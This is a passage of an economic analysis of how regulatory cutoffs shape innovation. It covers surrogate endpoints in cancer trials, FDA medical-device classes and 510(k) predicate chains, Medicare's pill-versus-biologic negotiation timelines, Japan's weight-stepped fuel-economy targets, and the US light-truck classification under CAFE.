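Budish and colleagues used the same comparison to estimate how many years of life patients lose because trials are slow. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for blood cancers of all kinds, but among other cancers, it improved mainly for the deadliest. If survival for other cancers had improved as much as it did for blood cancers with the same initial survival rate, five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In their data, raising the chance of surviving five years from zero to 100 percent adds 8.1 years of life, so each patient lost about 1.07 years on average (0.132 × 8.1). Repeating the calculation for each cancer and stage and multiplying by the number of patients gives about 890,000 lost life-years for Americans diagnosed in 2003.

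At $100,000 per life-year, the loss is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. Earlier diagnosis can make survival look longer without extending anyone's life, but screening spread mainly for breast, prostate and other non-blood cancers. It should therefore inflate their survival gains and make the estimated loss too small. The estimate also rests on a larger assumption, that surrogate endpoints explain why blood cancers did better. If chemotherapy happened to work better on blood cancers, the estimate includes a biological difference that slow trials did not cause.

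The 890,000 life-years are the estimated loss from the longer lag as a whole, not just the harm done by patents and impatience. Faster trials would save lives even if firms chose projects exactly as society would. The estimate also assumes that other cancers could have had surrogates as good as blood counts.

### Surrogates that predict poorly

Heart disease offers a precedent for good surrogates. The federally funded Framingham Heart Study followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. After further trials, the FDA accepted both as surrogates, and Budish and colleagues note that almost all modern heart drugs reached the market on evidence that they lowered one or the other. Cancer researchers are looking for similar surrogates. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Looking Beyond Overall Survival*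 (2025), an account of its workshop with the FDA, quotes the association's president, Lillian Siu, on the hope of finding endpoints that show a drug's effect much earlier than survival does.

The FDA already accepts weaker surrogates through its accelerated approval pathway, created in 1992. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) describes the required endpoint as "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" in a serious condition. The firm is supposed to confirm the benefit after the drug goes on sale.

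Many surrogates used for cancer have a poor record. According to esanum's *How well do cancer drugs really work?*, 305 of 392 FDA cancer approvals relied on a surrogate. Researchers later tested 153 of those drugs for an effect on survival and found a benefit for only 29, though some of the untested drugs may also work. Lown Institute's *Cancer drug approvals with new surrogate endpoints are common and concerning* describes a study of 194 surrogate-based approvals, 64 of which used an endpoint new for that cancer. The endpoint correlated relatively strongly with outcomes that matter to patients in only four of those 64.

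A surrogate can also work for one cancer and fail for another. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) gives the example of progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. It predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, but later studies found that the drug did not help patients live longer, and the approval ended. Critics writing in The Hospitalist (2025) reject the argument that overall survival is impractical to measure and want it to remain the standard.

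A poor surrogate can distort the direction of innovation by rewarding firms for developing drugs that improve the measurement whether or not patients benefit. It may also fail to help early-stage research. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that response rate, which is based on how many patients' tumours shrink, has become the most common surrogate behind cancer approvals, and that trials without a comparison group supported 37.2% of approvals in 2021–2025, up from 12.9% in 2006–2010. Response rate can't be measured in patients whose tumours have been surgically removed or in healthy people taking preventive drugs, because they have no tumour to shrink. Accepting it therefore probably speeds up late-stage research most, which would strengthen the tilt that Budish and colleagues found.

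Better surrogates for early disease take a long time to establish. According to the Institute for Progress, an effort to get the FDA to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials began in 2013 and succeeded in December 2025. Osteoporosis was a favourable case, because decades of trials had already measured bone density and nobody had to run new ones. Private firms have little reason to pay for such work, since every competitor can use the surrogate once the FDA accepts it.

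## Before and after a rule change: medical devices and Medicare drug prices

Budish and colleagues compared some cancers with others. Medical devices allow a more direct test because the FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a less strictly regulated class.

### Device classes and the 510(k) route

Congress created three classes of medical device in 1976. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, and most of their makers only have to register with the FDA and follow general rules. Class II covers moderate-risk products such as surgical mesh. Class III covers devices that support life or could cause serious injury, along with novel devices whose risks are unclear. A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, backed by clinical evidence.

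Most Class II devices reach the market by a lighter route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), about a third of devices entering the US market went through 510(k), 67% were exempt from any review, and 1% went through full approval.

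Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies that put the average cost of dealing with the FDA at $24 million for 510(k) and $75 million for full approval. A device with no suitable predicate falls into Class III automatically, although since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for a lower class. The threshold therefore depends on novelty as well as danger. On the survey's averages, a design too new for 510(k) has to be worth $51 million more than a familiar one to be the better project, before counting the longer wait.

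### Surgical mesh and its ancestors

Surgeons use mesh to support weak tissue, for example in hernia repair. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the equivalence claims behind the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Manufacturers typically cited a single predicate, only four or five years old, but that predicate had been cleared by comparison with an earlier one, and so on back. The median mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations. Of the 400 ancestors in the network, 97% descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to show that a mesh was safe or effective.

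One of the six, a polyester hernia mesh called Mersilene, had 183 descendants. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* describes how the ProteGen sling, a pelvic implant, used Mersilene as its predicate even though nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. Later pelvic meshes cited ProteGen. Reports of serious complications mounted, and in 2016 the FDA moved transvaginal mesh up to Class III.

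A device's chain of predicates can also include one that was recalled. The FDA cleared the Composix Kugel hernia patch in 2001. Its plastic ring could break and perforate the bowel, and the manufacturer recalled more than 137,000 patches between 2005 and 2007, according to *Are Surgeons Going to Be Left Holding the Bag*. Zargar and Carr found 24 later meshes descended from it. Among the 74 recent meshes with known predicates, 12 had this patch or one of two other recalled meshes in their ancestry. That doesn't prove they shared the flaw, since a later design may have dropped the faulty part.

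Such a chain gives designers a reason to change a little at a time, because each small change needs only a comparison with the last device, while the same improvements made all at once might need a clinical trial. The rule limits the size of each change more than the cumulative change, though. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that successive clearances have let significantly altered and even novel devices onto the market as equivalents. It is also hard to know how much bolder mesh design would have been under another rule, because manufacturers in many industries improve products in small steps without any regulator encouraging them. The six common ancestors also partly reflect how few meshes existed in 1976.

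Some high-risk devices also reached the market through the lighter route. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) describes metal-on-metal hip implants that reached patients without clinical trials and often needed repair surgery at four or more times the rate of traditional hip replacements. In 1990, Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for moving older Class III device types to full approval, but RAPS reports that the agency still hadn't finished by the end of 2012. Until it did, a company could avoid full approval for a high-risk device by keeping it similar to an old design.

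The FDA asked an Institute of Medicine committee to review the 510(k) route, and the committee recommended replacing it. Its main criticism was that equivalence to an earlier device is little evidence of safety when nobody ever evaluated that device. Congress had meant the route to be temporary, for use while the FDA classified the devices already on sale. But the committee saw no public-health crisis, and it thought that long use in clinics gave at least some confidence in older devices.

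The FDA rebuked the report, as California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process* noted. Industry had been making the opposite complaint, that 510(k) was too burdensome and delayed important devices. 510(k) is still the usual route for Class II devices. The committee did not judge whether 510(k) helps or hinders innovation, because it concluded that the data needed to tell did not exist.

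### What happened when the FDA moved devices down a class

Rogers has since assembled some of those data, linking FDA records to 1.2 million patents and to insurance claims. The December 2025 version of the study covers 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. The FDA moved other types because a company petitioned for it. Rogers left these out of the main results because the number of patents for them jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that companies petitioned when they already had inventions ready.

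The study uses difference-in-differences with three control groups. The first is device types that the FDA reclassified later. The second is types with similar uses and risks; for example, extended-wear contact lenses are the control for daily-wear ones. The third, which Rogers prefers, matches each reclassified type to two that never changed class but had similar numbers of patents and submissions over the previous five years. None of the comparisons shows diverging trends before reclassification. The timing was also hard to predict, since the FDA took about ten years to announce the contact lens decision.

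The table gives the results, using the matched controls where Rogers provides them. It also includes a large group of lower-risk devices, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998.

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | Up about 140% | Up 62%, not statistically significant |
| Device submissions per year | Up about 315% | No data, since most Class I devices need no submission |
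| New firms per year | Up 600% (first FDA submissions) | Up 72% (first patents) |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent change | Down |

The percentages for Class III devices are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Before the change, a typical device type had about eight patents and one submission a year, and the change added about 12 patents and three submissions. New firms entered roughly once every 14 years before the change and about once every two years after it. Comparisons with the other control groups give larger patent increases, up to about 300%.

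Submissions jumped at once, while patents rose gradually over several years. New research can't explain most of the jump, because firms had no time to do any. Rogers suggests that companies released products they had shelved because approval was too expensive, or products they were already selling in Europe. The slow rise in patents looks more like new research. The new patents drew two to three times as many citations as earlier ones, and those held by listed companies were worth about twice as much, judging by how share prices moved when the patents were granted.

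The subjects of the patents changed as well. Rogers sorted the patents by their wording and found especially large increases in those for catheters and delivery systems, and for polymers and coatings, after devices left Class III. After the move from Class II to Class I, the growth was in parts and connectors, which suggests modular designs and cheaper production. Stricter regulation had apparently held back some lines of work more than others within the same type of device.

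Firms with little FDA experience responded most. The least experienced quarter increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. Knowing how to get a device approved is apparently an asset, and a rule that makes this knowledge valuable also protects the firms that have it.

### New research or diverted research

Rogers checked whether the extra work on contact lenses and spinal implants had come from similar devices, which would mean the reclassification had mostly redirected research rather than added to it. Patents and submissions for closely related device types showed no statistically significant change. Rogers suggests that this is because inventors specialise. Many are practising doctors who work on the devices they use, so a doctor who implants spinal hardware is unlikely to have been designing something else.

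This is good evidence that most of the research was new to the field, although the test is imprecise. Related device types lost an estimated 2.4 patents a year relative to their controls, with a standard error of 1.6. The true loss could be zero, or more than five patents a year, which is nearly half of the gain in the reclassified types. But the related types had averaged only 0.4 patents a year before the change, so any diversion must have come from growth that would otherwise have happened there.

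People and money could also have come from further away. A new spinal implant company may employ engineers who would otherwise have worked on cars, and patent counts for neighbouring devices wouldn't show this. About a third of the patent increase disappears when Rogers uses a language model to screen out patents that don't describe a device. Rogers interprets that third as growth in complementary technologies, which is some sign of a spillover in the other direction.

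Full approval seems to have led firms to abandon projects in these device types more than it led them to move to similar ones. This affects estimates of the harm a threshold does, because society still gets a product when a firm switches to an exempt project. Here, society mostly seems to have got nothing until the FDA changed the class.

### Prices, safety and how far the results extend

The results for the move from Class II to Class I are less certain. The patent increase is statistically significant with two of the control groups but not with the preferred one. The price result covers only 15 device types, with two years of data from before the change. The estimated price change is −0.32 on a logarithmic scale, a fall of about 27% rather than 32%. When professional medical coders, instead of a language model, matched devices to procedures, the estimate shrank to −0.14.

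The most surprising result is that serious injuries fell after the FDA stopped reviewing the devices. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many Class II manufacturers a defence against injury claims, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large firms, which have more to lose in court, while small firms can escape large judgments through bankruptcy. In 2015, the FDA moved another group of devices, most of which had no such defence to lose, and Rogers found no change in their safety.

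In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier draft of Rogers's paper, Fiedler points out that the FDA's injury data began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many devices were moving to Class I. Few reports existed before then, so similar earlier trends in the two groups are weak evidence that they would have stayed similar without the rule change. Rogers now accepts that the added reports probably make the decline in injuries look larger than it was, but finds that reports from hospitals and other sources fell too. Product recalls also ended up about 50% lower than in the control group, although the recall data begin only in 2000.

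For devices leaving Class III, hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type relative to the matched controls, from a base of one every four years. This makes the safety evidence less reassuring than "no consistent change" suggests. Some of the increase must come from more people using the devices, but Rogers couldn't adjust for use because too few of these devices could be matched to procedures in the insurance data. A rough accounting in the study compares $10.9 million a year in added deaths and hospital stays per device type with $32 million in benefits from new patents. It counts a fifth of the patents' market value as a gain to society, and Fiedler questions both that fraction and the omission of research costs.

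All the results concern established types of device. The FDA chose them because it had come to understand their risks, and Rogers says that the estimates describe improvements to existing technology, not radically new devices. Fiedler doubts that the Class III results generalise even to other Class III devices, because the ones the FDA moved to a lower class were so different from the rest. Fiedler also asks why the FDA originally put the lower-risk devices in a different class from their supposed matches, but accepts the main finding that a device's class can have a big effect on patents and entry.

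Rogers also compared device types by age. Among 25 types that left Class III, including those that companies had petitioned for, Rogers estimated that the change reduced safety for types that had first appeared less than about 30 years earlier and improved it for older ones. Patents increased most for younger types. A regulator that waits until lighter rules are safe therefore gives up some of the research they would have brought, though 25 cases are too few to estimate the 30-year cutoff with much confidence.

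### The cost of being first

Rogers can't show how approval affects the first device of its kind, but Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how long those devices wait. In approvals from 1977 to 2007, the first firm to enter a new category of high-risk device spent about 28 months in review, compared with about 21 for the next entrant, a difference of 7.2 months, or 34%. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found that regulation favoured early entrants.

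Approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, so the FDA's need for time to understand new technology does not explain much of the delay. Published guidance on how the agency would judge a type of device did shorten approval times. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which summarises a presentation of the research, reports that review times fell by about 40% after the FDA issued guidance for nine kinds of device. Before that, both companies and the FDA had been unsure what evidence to collect and how to assess it.

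A pioneer thus pays to settle questions whose answers help its competitors. Stern estimates the cost of the delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The delay also uses up 16 to 21% of the time the pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. A firm with two equally promising ideas, one in a new category and one in a category where a rival already has approval, therefore has a reason to choose the second, or to wait for a rival to go first in the new category.

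The delay seems to affect small firms most. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among the firms that followed them. Stern treats this as consistent with the cost of delay but not proof of it, because firms short of money may avoid new markets for other reasons, such as the cost of teaching doctors to use an unfamiliar device. The study covers only devices that reached the FDA, so it excludes any pioneers that the delay deterred altogether.

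### Pills, biologics and Medicare prices

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, negotiate the prices of some drugs, with different waiting periods for two categories. Small-molecule drugs, most of which are pills, can be selected for negotiation 7 years after approval. Biologics, which are large molecules made in living cells and usually injected, can be selected after 11. The negotiated price applies about two years later, so a pill gets roughly 9 years at full price and a biologic 13. Critics call this difference the "pill penalty".

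If a drug had the same sales every year, then at a 10% discount rate, 9 years of sales would be worth 19% less to a firm at launch than 13 years. The real gap could be smaller, because the firm still earns revenue at the negotiated price and generics may arrive first. It could also be larger, because sales of many drugs are still growing in their ninth year. The gap is much wider for research on new uses of a drug. If a new use wins approval six years after the drug's launch, a pill has three years left at full price and a biologic has seven.

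Trials of approved drugs are therefore a sensible place to look for an early effect. *Do Early Signals Persist* (2026), from the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research group funded by drug companies, found that industry started 144.2 such trials a month before the law and 91.5 after it, a fall of 36.6%. But government-funded trials, which the law shouldn't affect, fell by 28.3% over the same period, so industry trials fell by only about 11% relative to them. In an NPC model that allows for earlier trends, industry trials dropped when the law passed and kept falling, while government trials showed no significant break.

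The way NPC chose its trials probably exaggerates the decline. The sample includes any trial of a drug that had won approval by March 2026, even if the trial took place before the approval. A drug in a trial that began in 2016 had ten years to win approval, while a drug in a trial that began in early 2025 had about one. The count would therefore tend to fall in the later years even without a change in the law. Government trials are a weak check on this if fewer of them test drugs still awaiting a first approval.

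The comparison between small-molecule drugs and biologics bears more directly on the direction of innovation. Industry's cancer trials fell by 40.7% for small molecules and 36.3% for biologics. NPC estimates that the shorter timeline reduced small-molecule trials by an additional 3.4 a month. Most of that gap arises because there were more small-molecule trials before the law. NPC's totals imply about 23.6 a month, compared with 17.1 for biologics, so a 36.3% fall in both would have produced a gap of 2.4. The steeper percentage decline in small-molecule trials accounts for only about one trial a month.

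In the same data, the small-molecule share of these cancer trials fell from 58% to 56%. Biologics had been gaining on small-molecule drugs for many years before 2022, as antibody drugs and other new technologies matured, so a shift of two percentage points could have happened without the law. NPC found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' earlier trends, but there may still have been one.

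*Inflation Reduction Act "Pill Penalty" and Small-Molecule Innovation*, a 2026 conference abstract by Baser, Rodchenko and Yuce, reports a much larger shift in investment. Venture capital for small-molecule start-ups fell by about 68%, from $2.0 billion to $640 million, and in 2024 biologics attracted roughly ten times as much. In surveys the abstract cites, 87% of pharmaceutical executives said they had changed their research or launch plans. However, the abstract describes no control group, and the law passed just as rising interest rates were ending a boom in biotechnology investment. Executives who oppose the law also have a reason to say in surveys that it is hurting research.

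An independent study by Kang, Liu and Ji (2026) counted all trials instead of only those of approved drugs. It found overall activity stable, as NPC acknowledges, but it also found that manufacturers with drugs subject to negotiation started fewer trials. Both results could be right, because a fall among a few affected firms can be too small to show up in a count of every trial in the world. NPC argues that the broad count mixes in too many unrelated changes, but its own narrower count has the selection problem described above.

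Trials of approved drugs can't reveal much redirection, because a company can't turn an approved pill into a biologic. If the pill is no longer worth testing for a new disease, the company cancels the trial, and the money may go to a biologic or to shareholders. Companies choose between the two kinds of drug at the start of a research programme, often a decade before approval. A large shift from pills to biologics should therefore appear first in early laboratory projects and patents, and only in the 2030s in the drugs that reach patients.

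## Counting products at a cutoff: car weight and the light-truck class

A carmaker can change a model's weight at its next redesign, whereas a drug company may need ten years to turn a new research plan into a product. Governments also record the weight of every model on sale, so researchers can count the cars on either side of a weight cutoff. Japan is well suited to this method because its fuel-economy targets fall in steps as weight rises.

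### Weight steps in Japan

In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) used official records of all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They counted each version of a model separately, giving about 1,100 to 1,700 entries a year. Under the older of the two schedules they studied, a car weighing 1,510 kg had a fuel-economy target of 13 kilometres per litre, or about 31 miles per gallon (mpg). At 1,520 kg, the target dropped to 10.5 kilometres per litre (about 25 mpg).

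An individual car may miss its target, but a maker's sales-weighted average fuel economy has to beat the average of its cars' targets. Adding ten kilograms to a car just below a weight step lowers that car's target, which makes compliance easier for the whole company. If the added weight doesn't carry the car over a step, the target stays the same and the car burns slightly more fuel. Makers therefore have a reason to add just enough weight to reach the next step.

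The table compares the number of models at five of the seven steps for ordinary cars, from 2001 to 2008, with the number expected from a fitted curve.

| Step (kg) | Target below and above (km per litre) | Models beyond the expected number | Observed count as a multiple of expected | Average weight added (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | 17.9 and 16.0 | 87 | 2.4 | 104 |
| 1,270 | 16.0 and 13.0 | 163 | 2.5 | 147 |
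| 1,520 | 13.0 and 10.5 | 285 | 3.8 | 115 |
| 1,770 | 10.5 and 8.9 | 144 | 3.5 | 129 |
| 2,020 | 8.9 and 7.8 | 127 | 8.5 | 121 |

In 2009 the government introduced a schedule with more and narrower steps, and the clusters moved to the new steps. That move is hard to explain without the rule.

The data show no obvious gap below each step, because the bunched models seem to have come from across the whole band beneath it, which is up to 250 kg wide. Assuming that each bunched model moved up from the band immediately below, Ito and Sallee estimated that about 10% of models gained weight because of the targets, by 110 kg on average. Some models probably crossed two steps, in which case the true increase was larger. These figures come from the working paper; the journal version, Ito and Sallee (2018), also finds that weight rose in response to the regulation.

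The estimate compares Japan's stepped targets with an equally demanding flat target, not with no regulation. Under a flat target, makers might have cut weight to save fuel, so cars could have ended up lighter than without regulation.

### What the extra weight cost

A heavier car protects the people inside it but is more dangerous to everyone else on the road. Ito and Sallee put a rough price on that danger, starting from an estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds raises a car's chance of being involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points over its lifetime. An extra 110 kg (about 242 pounds) therefore means roughly one more death for every 4,600 heavier cars. At $9.3 million per life, that costs about $2,000 per car. If 10% of the 5 million new cars sold each year are that much heavier, the total cost is $1.0 billion a year, from about 100 deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars.

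However, the calculation applies the 10% to sales, even though it is a share of models. If the bunched models sold half as well as the others, the cost would be half as large. The calculation also leaves out the extra fuel that heavier cars burn.

The weight-based targets may still have been better than some alternatives. In 2009 the government began paying buyers about $1,000 if they chose a model that already met its new target. A maker could qualify a model by improving its fuel economy, adding weight until its target fell, or both. Ito and Sallee used makers' choices for 675 models from 2008 to 2012 to estimate the relative cost of changing weight and fuel economy, then simulated three policies. In the simulations, weight-based targets were more efficient than a flat target without trading, because a flat target requires expensive improvements from heavy cars and little from light ones.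 But they were less efficient than a flat target with trading, in which makers that beat the target can sell credits to makers that miss it.

None of this shows directly that research changed direction. The records list a car's weight but not what engineers added to it, and making a car heavier takes little invention. An indirect effect on research is more plausible, because a maker that can meet its target by adding weight has less need to develop a more efficient engine.

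### What counts as a light truck

American fuel-economy rules also divide vehicles into categories. Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) programme in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, and treated cars separately from light trucks, which people then bought mainly for work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the standards. From 1996 to 2004, a maker's cars had to average 27.5 mpg and its light trucks only 20.7 mpg.

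Physical features decide which standard applies. Before the 2026 changes, a vehicle could become a light truck in several ways, including:

- an open cargo bed, or more room for cargo than for passengers;
- seats that fold away or come out to leave a flat cargo floor, although since model year 2012 this has worked only for vehicles with three rows of seats;
- four-wheel drive or a loaded-weight rating above 6,000 pounds, combined with at least four of five clearance measurements, such as the height of the underbody and the steepest slope the front bumper can clear.

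These tests give designers specific features to aim for. In model year 2011, NHTSA moved more than a million two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles (SUVs) into the car class. Since then, the same small crossover (an SUV built like a car) has often counted as a car if it has two-wheel drive and as a truck if it has four-wheel drive. A maker short of fuel-economy credit therefore has a reason to promote the four-wheel-drive version, even though it burns more fuel.

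Before model year 2011, CAFE did not cover vehicles rated above 8,500 pounds, so very large SUVs such as the Ford Excursion and the Hummer H2 were exempt. The rating is the most a vehicle may weigh when fully loaded, so a maker could raise it by fitting stronger springs and axles without making the empty vehicle much heavier. Starting with model year 2011, NHTSA extended the standards to passenger vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds.

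### The PT Cruiser

Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser, a tall hatchback launched for model year 2001, to count as a light truck. It had five seats and drove like a small car, but its rear seats could be removed to leave a flat floor, which was enough to qualify under the rules of the time.

Classifying a model as a truck can raise a company's truck average as well as give that model an easier standard. Suppose a company sells 80 cars that get 28 mpg, 80 trucks that get 20 mpg and 20 tall hatchbacks that get 25 mpg. CAFE averages the fuel used per mile, so a group's average is the number of vehicles divided by the sum of 1/mpg for each one. If the hatchbacks count as trucks, the truck average rises from 20 mpg to 100 / (80/20 + 20/25), or 20.8 mpg.

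| | Hatchbacks count as cars | Hatchbacks count as trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Car average (standard 27.5) | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| Truck average (standard 20.7) | 20.0 | 20.8 |

The company misses both standards if the hatchbacks count as cars but meets both if they count as trucks, even though every vehicle burns as much fuel as before. The hatchbacks are less efficient than the other cars but more efficient than the other trucks, so moving them to the truck group raises the average fuel economy of both groups.

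*The Taxation of Fuel Economy* (Sallee, 2010) describes this kind of design as relabelling cars as trucks. The PT Cruiser is a borderline case, because its removable seats were a real feature that some owners used. The rule probably influenced the car's seats and floor more than Chrysler's decision to build it, since many buyers wanted it for its 1930s styling.

### Why light trucks took over

According to the Environmental Protection Agency, light trucks made up about 19% of new vehicles in 1975. By 2004 their share was nearly half. It fell to about a third in 2009 and then climbed again. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to weaken the standards, put the share at 68%.

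NHTSA blames its own rules for part of the change. It says separate standards led makers to almost stop building station wagons, which counted as cars, in favour of minivans and crossovers, which could count as trucks. It adds that most of today's light trucks have little value off road or for moving cargo, and carry extra features only to meet the definition of a light truck. If NHTSA is right, makers didn't just relabel vehicles but redirected development work from one kind of family vehicle to another. But the agency was arguing for a change in the rules, and the decline of the station wagon alone doesn't show what would have replaced it under a single standard. Families may have preferred minivans anyway for their sliding doors and extra headroom.

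Fuel prices also mattered. Petrol was cheap for most of the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, when SUVs spread. The fall in the truck share by 2009 followed a jump in petrol prices, although a deep recession was also under way. Rising incomes would have favoured bigger vehicles even at constant fuel prices.

Since 1964 the United States has charged a 25% tariff on imported pickups and cargo vans, compared with 2.5% on cars for most of that time. The tariff protected Detroit's pickups from foreign competition and made them more attractive to invest in. But it can't directly explain why sales of passenger SUVs grew most, because American customs officials treat them as cars.

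Taxes have also favoured light trucks. The gas guzzler tax, which began in 1980, exempts them. It adds $1,000 to the price of a car that gets just under 22.5 mpg and up to $7,700 for one that gets less than 12.5 mpg. Business owners have also been able to deduct the cost of vehicles rated above 6,000 pounds faster than the cost of ordinary cars.

Sallee found that the gas guzzler tax applied to models with only 0.7% of the market in 2006, most of them expensive and foreign. The tax may still have mattered if it persuaded makers to stop building family cars with poor fuel economy and sell SUVs instead. Canada's version, which exempted pickups but covered SUVs and vans, allows a partial check. It applied to 14.6% of models in 2008, compared with 6.2% under the American tax in 2006. It covered more models even though it started at a lower mpg, so the American light-truck exemption seems to have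 excluded many vehicles.

Foreign sales suggest that buyers' tastes explain much of the shift to SUVs. SUVs now make up about half of new cars sold in Europe, which has no comparable light-truck class in its rules for passenger cars. But the comparison is imperfect, because Europe's emissions targets have long been easier for heavier cars. Carmakers also sell versions of the same SUV on both continents, so an American rule could have influenced what Europeans were offered.

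### A cheap loophole that carmakers left partly unused

Carmakers' efforts to avoid the standards are one measure of how much the standards influenced them. Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, studied a fuel-economy credit for vehicles that could run on ethanol as well as petrol. Equipping a vehicle to burn ethanol cost roughly $100 to $200, and the maker got the credit even if the owner never bought ethanol. The rules capped the total credit at 1.2 mpg for each fleet.

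American makers often used less of the bonus than the cap allowed. If meeting the standards in other ways had been very expensive, they should have used all of it first. Anderson and Sallee reasoned that a company using only part of the bonus must have other ways to comply that cost about the same. They estimated that raising the standard by 1 mpg would have cost these companies only $9 to $27 per vehicle.

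The figure of $9 to $27 per mpg also gives a rough value for truck status. A light truck was judged against 20.7 mpg instead of 27.5, and that 6.8 mpg difference was worth about $60 to $180 per vehicle. That could easily justify a removable seat, but it seems too small to explain why a company would develop a whole line of SUVs.

The argument has limits. The estimate covers the decade to 2006, when the standards had barely changed for years. Truck status may have been worth more in the early 1980s, when the car standard was rising quickly and Chrysler was developing its first minivans. Companies also plan new models around the standards they expect several years later, which may be stricter. The calculation also leaves out the gas guzzler tax, which could make truck status worth thousands of dollars for a vehicle with very low fuel economy.

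### Targets based on a vehicle's footprint

The early standards set the same mpg target for every car fleet, whatever the size of its cars. Makers could therefore comply by selling smaller, lighter cars, which NHTSA says increased the risk of injury or death for their occupants. Since model year 2011, each vehicle's target has depended on its footprint, the area of the rectangle between its four wheels. For cars in model year 2012, the target fell by roughly half a mile per gallon for each extra square foot, from about 36 mpg at 41 square feet to about 28 at 56. A maker's fleet still had to meet the average of its vehicles' targets.

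Within the range, each extra square foot makes the target slightly easier. Because the target changes smoothly, rather than in steps as in Japan, no particular size brings a sudden reward, but makers have a reason to enlarge many vehicles slightly. Trucks also kept their own, easier curve, so the line between cars and trucks remained.

A smooth curve also makes the effect harder to measure, because there is no cutoff where researchers can look for bunching. Ito and Sallee cite a simulation by Whitefoot and Skerlos, based on engineering estimates of design costs, which predicted that larger footprints would be a major part of carmakers' response to tighter standards. The simulation did not measure what carmakers actually did, and American vehicles had been growing before the change.

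Supporters of size-based targets argue that they encourage useful research. A maker can meet a flat target by shrinking its vehicles or developing fuel-saving technology. Footprint targets remove most of the benefit of shrinking, so the maker has to rely more on technology, and other companies may learn from what it develops. Ito and Sallee accept that this could justify some distortion in vehicle size, but suggest that subsidising the technology directly may be more efficient. They are less persuaded by the safety argument for larger cars, which protect their occupants but put other people at greater risk. They cite a model by Jacobsen in which footprint standards are roughly neutral for safety overall.

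American makers could also trade credits, which weakens the main economic case for varying targets by vehicle size. A company that finds compliance expensive can buy credits from one that finds it cheap, whatever size of vehicles each makes.

### The 2026 reclassification

NHTSA has changed the line between cars and trucks in its final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which its administrator signed on 25 September 2026. The rule also amends the standards, and its stated aims include removing distortions that led makers to design vehicles against market demand. Cuccio (2026), in *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule*, writes that the new definition of a light truck will reclassify some current trucks as cars.

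NHTSA's December 2025 proposal would reserve the truck class for vehicles that can actually go off road, carry heavy loads or tow, starting in model year 2028. According to S&P Global Mobility, three rows of seats would no longer qualify a vehicle as a truck, which would affect minivans and most three-row SUVs built like cars. The off-road test would also become stricter. To measure hauling ability, NHTSA proposed a "work factor" that reflects how much a vehicle can carry and tow.

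NHTSA expected a large fraction of light trucks to change class. It judged that most of them could not realistically go off road and were of little use for cargo. Light trucks are 68% of new vehicles, so if that whole group were reclassified, more than a third of all new vehicles would change from trucks to cars. The final rule may reclassify a different number, and its standards do differ from the proposal's. The proposal raised the standards by 0.25% a year after 2027 and projected an average of 34.5 mpg in model year 2031. NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) reports that the final rule has increases of up to 1% a year and an average of 34.9 mpg.

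Moving crossovers back into the car class reverses the PT Cruiser example. Crossovers use more fuel than most cars but less than most pickups, so the move worsens the average fuel economy of both classes without changing the combined average. NHTSA therefore proposed new footprint curves for both classes. If the standard for cars were lower after the change, part of the drop would come from counting crossovers as cars, so comparing the old and new numbers directly would exaggerate how far the rules had loosened.

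In principle, researchers could use the reclassification to test how much the old cutoff shaped design. If carmakers added third rows and four-wheel drive mainly to qualify vehicles as trucks, those features should become less common in vehicles that can no longer qualify, but not in those that still can. Some demand would presumably remain either way, since some families want a third row.

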